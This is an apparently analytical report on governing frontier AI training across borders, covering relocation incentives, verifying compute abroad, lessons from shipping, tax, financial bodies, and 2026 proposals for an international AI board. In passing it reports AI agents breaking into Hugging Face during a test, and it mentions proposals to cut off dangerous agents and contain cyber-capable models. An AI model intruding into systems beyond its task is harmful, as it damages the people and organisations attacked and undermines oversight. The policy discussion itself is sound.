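A government that ties its law to the place of training risks losing the training. Whether a company actually gains by leaving depends on three amounts over the same period:

C > M + R

C is the compliance cost that the company escapes, M is the cost of moving, and R is the revenue it loses. C includes only costs that end when the company moves, so it excludes the cost of any report the company must still file after moving its data centre.

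The next table applies the condition to a law that costs a developer $150 million over five years. All figures are invented and are in millions of dollars.

| The law applies because of | What the company does | C | M | R | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place of training | Trains in another state | 150 | 60 | 0 | Gains 90 |
| Seat | Moves its seat | 150 | 400 | 0 | Loses 250 |
| Sale | Trains in another state | 0 | 60 | 0 | Loses 60 |
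| Sale | Stops selling in the market | 150 | 20 | 8,000 | Loses 7,870 |

Complying with the law costs the same in every row, but training elsewhere saves money only if the law's reach depends on where the model is trained. If it depends on where the model is sold, the company has to give up $8 billion in revenue to avoid $150 million in compliance costs. Strictly, R should be lost profit, because the company also saves the cost of serving those customers. If a quarter of the revenue were profit, the company would still lose $2 billion.

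The company might, however, do better to leave a small market. If it expected only $100 million of revenue there, leaving would cost $120 million in total and save $150 million. A simple duty to give notice might cost $1 million over the same five years, which would be worth paying to stay in almost any market. A small state can therefore require notice with little risk of losing the product, but it would struggle to impose costly tests on its own.

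Similar laws elsewhere reduce what a developer gains by leaving a country. Suppose a developer has already prepared its documents for the EU and California, and adapting them for South Korea costs $5 million. Leaving South Korea would save it only that $5 million, however much the original documents cost.

Delay could matter more than any of these costs. Holding back a model for three months might cost a leading developer far more than the law's paperwork, especially if a rival released first. The American, European and Korean laws don't make developers wait for approval before release, which is one reason to expect C to stay small. A legislature that added such a requirement would give developers a much stronger reason to leave, so it would need a more valuable market to keep them.

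### A race to the bottom, or to the top

In a race to the bottom, governments weaken their rules one after another to attract or keep companies. Developers have encouraged fears of such a race. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the company might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, but two days later he said it had no plans to leave. In August 2024 OpenAI warned that SB 1047 would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Senator Wiener replied that the bill would cover companies doing business in the state wherever they had their headquarters. He was right that relocating would not exempt developers that wanted to keep selling there.

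Economists have studied whether stricter environmental rules drive factories away. Adam Jaffe and colleagues (1995), in *Environmental Regulation and the Competitiveness of U.S. Manufacturing*, reviewed two decades of research and found little evidence of large effects. For most industries, the cost of controlling pollution was small compared with wages, transport and access to customers. But Rema Hanna (2010) compared American multinationals that faced stricter air-pollution rules with others that did not, and found that the rules raised the affected companies' foreign output by about 9 per cent, though the companies did not especially favour developing countries.

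*Footloose and Pollution-Free* (2005), by Josh Ederington, Arik Levinson and Jenny Minier, helps explain why the average effect of environmental costs on trade is small. The industries with the highest pollution costs also tend to be the hardest to move, such as those with heavy plants near their materials or customers. Environmental costs had a larger effect on trade in industries that could move easily.

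Frontier AI resembles the first group in the size of its costs, since filing a notice costs very little compared with a training run. It resembles the second because a run can easily be moved. The research therefore gives little reason to worry that cheap duties will drive training abroad, but much more reason to worry about expensive duties tied to the place of training. The research also covers factories, whose closure causes visible job losses, whereas a government might not notice the loss of a training run unless somebody reported it.

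Developers do move training abroad when they have enough to gain. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training new models in data centres in Southeast Asia, where they could use advanced Nvidia chips that American export controls kept out of China. The report relied on unnamed sources, but it fits the companies' interest in better chips, which are worth far more to a developer than relief from reporting. The case shows that large companies can train abroad, but it is weak evidence of whether a duty to give notice would make them do so. Their chatbots still need a Chinese filing before they can serve the public in China, because that rule applies to the service, wherever the model was trained.

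The political scientist David Vogel described movement in the opposite direction in *Trading Up* (1995). California set stricter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the United States, and from 1977 Congress let other states adopt them. Carmakers already had to meet the limits to sell in California, so they had less reason to oppose them elsewhere, and several other states adopted them. Vogel called this the California effect, and Bradford's Brussels effect builds on it. An American state also needs federal permission for its stricter rules. In 2025, Congress and President Trump revoked California's permission for its newest car rules.

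Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* expects a few early states to set a de facto national standard for AI in much this way. Illinois adopted California's main duties and added an audit, as Vogel would predict. But New York gave up its ban on releasing dangerous models, and most of its original fines, to match California more closely. A large market can lead a stricter neighbour to weaken its rules as well as lead others to strengthen theirs, because developers care more about having one set of rules than about exactly how strict they are.

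Companies do sometimes withhold products, as Meta did with its image-reading Llama models. Google opened its Bard chatbot to most of the world in May 2023 but to the EU only in July. Meta's social network Threads reached the EU five months after its American launch, and Apple's AI features reached European iPhones about six months late. These disputes concerned privacy and competition law, so they are only indirect evidence about the AI Act. But all three products eventually launched in the EU, as the condition predicts for a market of 450 million people. Because the law depends on sale, when a developer decides not to sell a model in the EU, the EU loses the product and the Commission no longer receives notice of the model.

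### Checking a run in another country

Every duty in the invented example depends on a number the company calculates itself. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on developers' own figures, and that none has an independent technical way to check them. According to Better Regulation's *Article 52 Procedure*, the Commission can designate a model it was never told about only if it "becomes aware" of the model, and the clause gives officials no way to discover such models.

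Training abroad makes the problem worse, mainly because international law bars officials from using their powers on another state's territory without its consent. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that South Korea's ministry can carry out on-site investigations of companies it suspects of breaking the safety rules. But its inspectors can't enter a data centre in another state unless that state lets them. The European Commission can demand documents from a provider that sells in Europe and fine it for false answers. It has much less power over the company that rented out the chips, which may have no European business.

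The country where a model was trained may also forbid its developer to cooperate with regulators in the country where it is sold. China's Data Security Law of 2021 bars organisations from giving data stored in China to foreign judicial or law-enforcement authorities without official approval. A developer that trained a model in China could therefore be fined in Europe for withholding its records, or penalised in China for handing them over without approval.

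Access to the finished model doesn't settle the question. An official who examines the weights can count the parameters, N in the formula C ≈ 6 × N × D. The number of training tokens, D, is in records at the developer or the data centre, and the weights don't reveal it. If N is 1.5 × 10^12, the run passes 10^26 FLOP once D exceeds about 1.1 × 10^13 tokens:

6 × (1.5 × 10^12) × (1.1 × 10^13) ≈ 10^26 FLOP

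The official would need reliable evidence of D to know whether the model was above or below the threshold. Even an honest figure may look wrong to a foreign regulator because, as *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out, there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute.

The host state and its companies hold most of the other evidence. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates cloud companies' billing and usage records as the most readily available source, though they don't cover chips that a developer owns. In cooperative conditions, software has recognised AI training from power and network use with 95 per cent accuracy. Electricity figures alone are weaker evidence, since a climate simulation also draws a lot of power for weeks. Chips that securely count their own operations would give better evidence, but would take up to four years to develop and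 about four more to become common.

California's legislature seems to have noticed the problem. The state's Department of Technology reviews the law's definitions every year and, according to AGORA's text, must aim for ones that people other than the developer can verify. The department can only recommend changes, such as a definition based on test results or revenue, and no new definition would give its staff access to a data centre in another country.

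Financial regulators have faced a similar obstacle and partly overcome it. A 2002 American law requires inspections of the firms that audit companies listed on US stock exchanges, including foreign auditors. China refused access for years. In 2020 Congress voted to remove companies from American exchanges if inspectors could not examine their auditors for three years in a row. The two governments reached an agreement in August 2022, and that December the American inspectors announced that they had full access for the first time. Similarly, the EU could in principle allow a model to be sold only if it gets access to the training records. But it would have to be willing to lose the model, and the American threat worked partly because Chinese companies had no equally good place to raise money.

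### Remedies from shipping, tax and the chip trade

Shipowners have long been able to choose their regulator, because a ship is subject to the law of the state where it is registered. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands now register more than two-fifths of the world's shipping capacity, mostly for foreign owners. In 1978 the *Amoco Cadiz*, a Liberian-registered tanker, broke up off Brittany and spilled more than 200,000 tonnes of oil. Four years later, fourteen European maritime authorities agreed to inspect foreign ships in their own ports, a practice known as port-state control.

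Inspectors apply international safety conventions and share their results in a common database. They check ships with poor records more often, and after roughly one inspection in 25 they detain a dangerous ship until its owner repairs it. They give "no more favourable treatment" to ships from states that haven't joined a convention, so an owner gains little by registering a ship in such a state.

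The equivalent for AI would be for the states where a developer sells its models to test them by one standard, share the findings, and examine developers with poor records more closely. It would not matter how lax states A and B were. But port inspectors can walk into the engine room, whereas a regulator testing a model sees only the result of its training. Port inspectors also enforce detailed conventions, and governments have no comparable standard for dangerous capabilities. A model that its developer keeps for internal use would not be inspected at all. Port-state control is therefore a good pattern for evaluating models on sale but a poor one for requiring notice of training.

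The global minimum tax comes closer to solving the problem of notice. Since 2021 more than 130 countries have agreed in principle that multinational groups with revenue of at least €750 million should pay at least 15 per cent tax wherever they earn profits. If a subsidiary pays only 5 per cent on €200 million of taxable profit, the parent company's country can collect the difference:

(15% − 5%) × €200 million = €20 million

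If that country does not collect the €20 million, other countries where the group operates can. The low-tax country therefore no longer attracts the group by charging less, and may as well collect the money itself. Several low-tax countries, including the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, have introduced taxes to do so.

A top-up rule for training would give state B the first chance to require a notice. If it didn't, state A would require one because the developer is based there. If state A didn't either, the states where the developer sells could require one. State B would gain nothing by not requiring a notice, since the company would have to file somewhere. State A's requirement would also cover models that the developer never sells, which laws based on sale mostly can't.

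Politics is the main obstacle. In January 2026, under American pressure, the countries taking part in the tax agreed to exempt groups with American parent companies from the top-up charges that other countries impose on profits earned elsewhere. An AI rule with the same exemption would not cover most of the developers it was meant for. The top-up would also work for notices but might do little for inspections. A tax office can work out a missing payment from a company's accounts, but state A can't inspect a training run in state B after it has ended.

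The third proposal, in Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), is for governments to let a developer accumulate large numbers of advanced chips only if it takes part in a reporting regime. An international "Secure Chips Agreement" would stop exports of these chips to states without a certified regime of their own. Belfield notes that many steps in making the chips depend on one to three companies, whereas each item on the nuclear exporters' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. The agreement would begin with a register of chips, then add random audits and later security features in the hardware.

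In the invented example, state B would have to adopt a duty to notify before anyone could equip a large data centre there. That would solve the problem of a host state with no such duty and, unlike a rule on sale, would apply to unreleased models. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a related rule that tied many countries' access to large numbers of chips to security conditions. The Trump administration abandoned it in May, before companies had to comply.

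The objections are serious. The few countries that control the supply would set conditions for everyone else, and others could reasonably fear that Washington would cut them off over an unrelated dispute. Such pressure also encourages states to make their own chips, which China is already doing, and each new supplier would weaken the agreement. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* adds that export controls don't by themselves show who uses a chip after its sale, or for what. Belfield acknowledges that the case would weaken if better algorithms reduced the need for large concentrations of chips, and expects such institutions to take years or decades to build.

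A reporting duty based on a developer's seat would need far less administration. If the United States and China each required their own developers to report large training runs wherever they took place, officials would learn of most frontier models, including those never released outside the company. Developers could still try to move their seats, but a government can base the duty on where the company is actually run, as many countries already do when deciding where a company owes tax.

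## Proposals of 2026 for an international AI board

Neither the United States nor China requires its developers to report large training runs. In the autumn of 2026, other governments began proposing an international body for frontier AI. The proposals ranged from a UN institution that could verify what developers do to Canada's proposed board of officials and testers. By early December, none of these bodies existed.

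### The statement of September 2026

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint statement on 21 September, as leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly. The Dutch government published it a day later, which is why some accounts date it to the 22nd. The text, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), has separate demands for three groups:

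- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and enough access for independent evaluators to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluations.
- UN members should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds.

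Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the leaders' statement is not binding, sets no thresholds and creates no agency. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) does describe the measures the leaders want as binding. The statement doesn't call for slower development. Its demand for mandatory testing depends on legislatures, because companies can't make testing mandatory for themselves.

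The statement covers evaluation, incident reports and some publication, but not notice of training runs. A model's capabilities trigger the convening of states, so an institution built on this text could learn of a dangerous model later than the European Commission, which providers must notify of planned runs.

Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The model is ambitious because the agency's inspectors enter nuclear sites under agreements that states have signed, and nothing comparable exists for data centres. The UN's existing bodies on AI do much less. In Geneva in July, UN members held their first dedicated meeting on AI governance. Statements there included the European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). The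 UN's scientific panel reported on the day the leaders' statement appeared. According to Lianhe Zaobao's *20多国发联合声明 吁对前沿AI设具约束力安全措施*, the panel recommended several layers of protection, as in aviation and nuclear power, including limits on agents' tools and a way to cut off an agent that behaves dangerously.

The original text has signatures from 20 countries: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. There are 22 signatures in total because Finland's president and prime minister both signed, as did Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. Press reports disagree about the number of countries. *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) counts 20, while *Dutch government publishes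 frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counts 21 and the European Commission, probably because it counts Finland twice.

The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan, India and South Korea were not among the signatories when the statement appeared. Of the 20 countries that had signed, only Canada and the United Arab Emirates are home to companies that signed the Seoul commitments. Most of the signatories are markets for frontier models and could be harmed by their failures. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, gave a reason that fits their position, saying in The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* that safeguards need international cooperation because the risks cross borders.

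### Washington's objections

President Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September that the United States rejects any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, as Karadeglija reports. Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* reports that he has also claimed the growing calls for regulation result from a conspiracy. He objects to foreign control as such, so a better-designed board might not overcome his objection.

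Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a more practical argument. Lianhe Zaobao reports that he told CNBC the company's management, rather than a group of AI agents, was responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. If so, the remedy is better management, which is roughly what the White House asked of six companies in its accord a week later. The argument is weaker for the victims of such an attack, who may be in another country and have no influence over the company's managers.

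The American position does leave room for talks between governments, since Washington agreed to its AI dialogue with China in the same week.

### Canada's technology stability board

Prime Minister Mark Carney suggested in mid-September that governments create an AI safety board like the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system and makes recommendations. Narcity reports that his AI minister, Evan Solomon, described a "technology stability board" that would evaluate models before release to make sure they were "aligned" with what they are supposed to do.

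A board modelled on the FSB would do a different job from one that tested AI models. The FSB doesn't test banks, and it needs only a small secretariat because national officials do most of its work. A board that tested models would need specialists, computing power and unreleased models from developers, and would more closely resemble Britain's AI Security Institute. It is unclear from Solomon's public remarks which kind Canada has in mind.

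If the board tests models, it should be careful about what it announces. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, cites the British institute's own warning that evaluations can't yet certify a system as safe. Nobody can list every way a model might cause harm. The board could report that a model had helped testers break into a network, but it would have much less basis for declaring another model "aligned" because that model had not helped them.

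Solomon discussed safety with G20 ministers on 18 September and the board with his G7 counterparts four days later. Von der Leyen said Europe would work with countries including Canada on evaluation, early warnings and AI security, but she did not clearly endorse the board. The November open letter to EU leaders called for checks on providers' claims and, Uuk reports, asked the leaders to back the Canadian proposal by name.

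Andrew Bailey, chair of the Financial Stability Board and governor of the Bank of England, wrote to G20 finance ministers in August that many countries had no protocols for managing the development and release of advanced models. *Bank of England governor warns advanced AI could pose risks* (Dayanc, 2026) quotes his call for steps toward safe release "on a global basis". Bailey considers AI's effect on cyberattacks the most immediate concern for the financial system, according to The Straits Times' *AI-driven cyber risk is top concern for global financial stability*.

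Canada has been cautious about leading the effort. When asked on 23 September whether Canada was leading it, Solomon pointed to planned rules on chatbots and a $150 million investment in Yoshua Bengio's work on safer AI. Global News (2026) reports that on 3 December he said "we need to set something up very quickly", but did not answer directly when reporters asked whether the board would definitely exist.

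About 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, proposed a narrower body in October. Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026) says it would set standards for containing models skilled at cyberattacks, keep a register of serious incidents, and eventually make that register public. The scientists also want developers to keep frontier models disconnected from outside networks at first. Their plan fits the events of 2026 better than a board that examines models shortly before release, because AI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

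### Paris, Brussels and London

On 9 November President Emmanuel Macron held a remote meeting with governments and companies, which produced the Paris Call. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI but not Google, Meta or xAI. Three American developers thus supported international cooperation that their own government had attacked, at least in a text with no penalties.

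The signatories of the Paris Call promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They also agreed to publish non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format and to create a public repository for testing methods and results. National authorities would still set safety standards or recognise those set by others, so the Paris Call creates no new regulator.

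The official Canadian and French versions differ by one significant word. Both call for quick results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management, but Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the French presidency's version, adds "verification". Verification would let somebody check what developers report, and existing reporting rules mostly don't provide for that.

CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the text has no means of enforcement, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026). Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French announcement included no timetable or sanctions. After the meeting, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported closer technical cooperation but stressed that states could monitor models in different ways.

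The EU renewed its push for a global agreement after the American elections in November. Democrats won both chambers of Congress, partly because of concerns about AI and data centres. Uuk, summarising the Financial Times, reports that Brussels hopes a weakened Trump and a voter backlash against technology companies will make a deal more likely. Von der Leyen saw a chance to discuss global governance with the new Congress but expected it to take time. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, is pursuing the issue through the G7, G20 and UN.

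The elections probably help American legislation more than they help an international board. Congress can't negotiate with foreign governments, and a treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate as well as the president's agreement. An informal board wouldn't need a treaty, but the American officials on it would answer to the president.

Britain will chair the G20 in 2027, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to broker a global AI agreement that year. Libnanews reports that he plans to put AI at the top of the agenda and advance international standards. The G20 includes both the United States and China, which gives Britain a better forum than the September statement had. But the G20 works by consensus, so either country can block a text.

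Britain also chaired the G20 when its leaders created the Financial Stability Board (FSB) at their London summit in April 2009, by enlarging an existing forum of financial officials and giving it a broader mandate. At the time, however, banks had just failed in several countries, and the US government wanted the new body.

### How financial bodies spread rules they cannot impose

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from about two dozen economies. Its charter creates no legal obligations, but members agree to review one another's policies and to let the International Monetary Fund and World Bank examine their financial systems. The FSB publishes the reviews and reports to the G20 on which countries have carried out agreed reforms. Officials from countries that are behind must explain the delay to colleagues whose banks have already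 borne the cost of the reforms.

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, founded in 1974, also uses grades. Under its best-known standard, from 1988, a bank should have capital worth at least 8 per cent of its assets, weighted by risk. A bank with $100 billion of risk-weighted assets would need $8 billion of capital that could absorb losses. The committee had members from only a dozen countries at the time, but more than 100 countries eventually adopted the standard. Investors understood the ratio, and a bank that fell short could expect to pay more for borrowed money or have trouble opening branches abroad.

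Since 2012 the Basel Committee has graded members' laws against its standards on a four-step scale and published the results. Powerful members can accept a bad grade and keep their rules. In 2014 the committee gave the EU's capital rules the second-lowest grade, "materially non-compliant", but the EU kept its main exceptions, including easier treatment of loans to small businesses. Powerful members can also delay adoption elsewhere. The United States had still not adopted the committee's 2017 set of capital rules by the end of 2025, and Britain and the EU postponed parts of it, largely to avoid putting their banks at a disadvantage.

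The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 founded in 1989 to fight money laundering, applies the most pressure. More than 200 jurisdictions have committed themselves to its standards, directly or through regional bodies. It works in stages:

1. Officials from other countries examine a state's laws, visit it, and interview regulators, police and banks.
2. The FATF or a regional body discusses their report and publishes ratings for the state's laws and for how well they work.
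3. A state with poor ratings normally has a year to improve.
4. If it doesn't, the FATF can put it on a public "grey list" with a plan of reforms.
5. Foreign banks check its customers more carefully, which slows payments and raises costs.
6. The FATF removes the state once inspectors confirm the reforms on site.

At least five countries that signed the September statement have had the method applied to them. Iceland, Kenya, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates have each been on the grey list at some point since 2019.

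In 2022 the FATF reported that 76 per cent of countries had satisfactory laws under its standards, up from 36 per cent in 2012. Its ratings had changed behaviour more slowly than laws. Of 120 jurisdictions, 97 per cent had only low or moderate effectiveness at getting private businesses to prevent money laundering and terrorist financing.

Evidence suggests that the list itself causes some of the legal change. In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, Julia Morse (2019) found that listed states criminalised terrorist financing sooner than other states, and traced part of the pressure to banks and investors. In *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an International Monetary Fund study of 89 emerging and developing countries, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold (2021) found that grey-listing was associated with an average fall in capital inflows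 of 7.6 per cent of GDP. They controlled for many other influences, but listed countries often have several problems at once, so the list may not have caused the whole fall.

An experiment by Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman shows that this pressure misses rich countries. For *Global Shell Games* (2014), they posed as customers and emailed more than 3,700 firms around the world, asking for companies with hidden owners. Nearly half of the firms that replied did not ask for proper identification. Firms in tax havens, which had been under pressure for years, followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries, including the United States. The FATF gave the United States its lowest rating on company ownership in 2016 but never listed it.

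### Would the same methods work for AI?

| Condition | FSB and Basel Committee | FATF | An AI board in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | About 30 banks of global importance and several hundred others active abroad | Many thousands of banks, lawyers and dealers | Perhaps ten to twenty frontier developers |
| Secrecy | Banks publish capital ratios; supervisors can see their loans | Laws are public; reviewers interview officials and banks | Weights, unreleased models and many test tasks are secret |
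| Leading states | The United States and China are members | Both are members | The United States refuses; China has not signed the September or Paris texts |
| Cost of exclusion | Dearer borrowing and fewer foreign branches | Slower payments and less foreign investment | Lost sales for developers, but lost access to models for members |

The small number of firms is an advantage because a board could know every frontier developer. But peer review works best among governments with similar responsibilities. Basel members all supervise large banks, so each can expect to be examined as it examines others. Kenya and Iceland have no frontier developers for American officials to examine in return.

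Secrecy makes it hard to rate models but is much less of an obstacle to rating laws. Reviewers could use mostly public documents to check whether a state requires evaluations, notice of training runs, and publication of developers' safety frameworks. The EU would pass the notice test and the United States would fail it. These grades would show governments exactly which duties their laws lacked, though the FATF's figures suggest they would reveal little about whether any model was safe.

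Exclusion from the board would put less pressure on a country than grey-listing does. A grey-listed country needs foreign banks more than they need it, whereas the countries outside the board would be the ones that supply the best frontier AI models.

### Certifying whole jurisdictions

Robert Trager and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed backing a rating of this kind with trade restrictions. An International AI Organization would set minimum standards and certify states, rather than companies or models, after examining their laws and regulators. Member states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions. They could also stop exporting specialised chips to those jurisdictions, much as in the proposed Secure Chips Agreement. Every developer in a state would suffer if the state failed certification, so developers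 would have reason to lobby for adequate rules.

Scholefield and colleagues give the plan's compute threshold as 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the American and Korean thresholds. DeepSeek's V3, trained with about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, would exceed it. The thresholds in the other treaty proposals they review range from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP.

Aviation already has a limited version of this system. The US Federal Aviation Administration rates other countries' aviation authorities, and airlines from a country that fails can't add flights to the United States. This restriction applied to Mexican airlines from May 2021, when the FAA downgraded Mexico, until September 2023, when Mexico regained the higher rating after changing its law and improving its inspections. The downgrade penalized airlines for their regulator's faults, which is the incentive that Trager and colleagues want.

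A ban on goods would be much harder to enforce than a ban on flights, because customs officers could not tell whether an engineer had used an American model to design one part of a German car. A ban limited to AI services would be more practical, and the EU can already order an individual model off its market. A government that treats imports differently by origin may also have to defend the ban before the World Trade Organization.

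The threat also depends on the size of the group. Suppose developers in a host state make profits of P a year from selling AI, and members of the agreement account for a share s of those profits. The host state gains by seeking certification if:

s × P > K

K is the yearly cost of meeting the standard, including delays. If P were $25 billion and K were $5 billion, both invented figures, members would need more than a fifth of the market for exclusion to cost the host state more than compliance. The 20 countries that signed in September produce roughly 15 per cent of world output. If their share of the AI market were the same, exclusion would cost the host $3.75 billion a year, less than the $5 billion for compliance. With the rest of the EU, their share would be about a quarter and the host's loss would rise to $6.25 billion. But the condition leaves out the members' own losses. They would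 have to give up the models, and a host government that expected them to back down could ignore the threat.

### A board without the United States and China

Supporters can point out that developers already answer to governments outside their home countries, as OpenAI and Anthropic do to the European Commission. A board could help its members ask for the same documents, accept the same test formats and warn one another of incidents. Their institutes have already run joint tests, which the board could build on. A small state that joined would gain expertise it couldn't afford alone.

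The treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, which governments signed in Ottawa in 1997, is a Canadian precedent for going ahead without the great powers. More than 160 states joined, though the United States, China and Russia did not, and trade in the mines almost stopped. Yet Estonia, Finland and Latvia left around the start of 2026 because they feared Russia, which had never given up the mines. Members of an AI agreement might likewise abandon limits they thought were helping a rival.

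The main objection to such a board is that it could be denied access to models. Most frontier developers are based in the United States or China, whose governments can tell them not to cooperate. Aerdts (2026), a Dutch state secretary, confirmed to parliament that European users had no say when the American export-control directive of June 2026 cut off Anthropic's models. A board could lose a model during an evaluation in the same way. It would also have no inspectors at training runs in either country, and its standards couldn't stop people from downloading a dangerous model that a Chinese company had published.

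Matthias Spielkamp, who heads the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, objects for a different reason. He argues in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on as before. He would prefer governments to enforce European law and existing laws against hacking, with prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions. The EU can do much of this while it negotiates, so the two approaches mainly compete for officials' time.

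Whether the board could work without the United States and China depends on its task. Twenty governments could agree on a form for incident reports, publish comparable test results and grade one another's laws without anyone else's permission. They could not reliably test every frontier model before release, because that requires the developer to cooperate and its government to allow it. They also could not count on being told about training runs for models that nobody intended to sell to them.

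A small group can also grow. China joined the FATF in 2007, eighteen years after it was founded, but the United States had been a member from the start.
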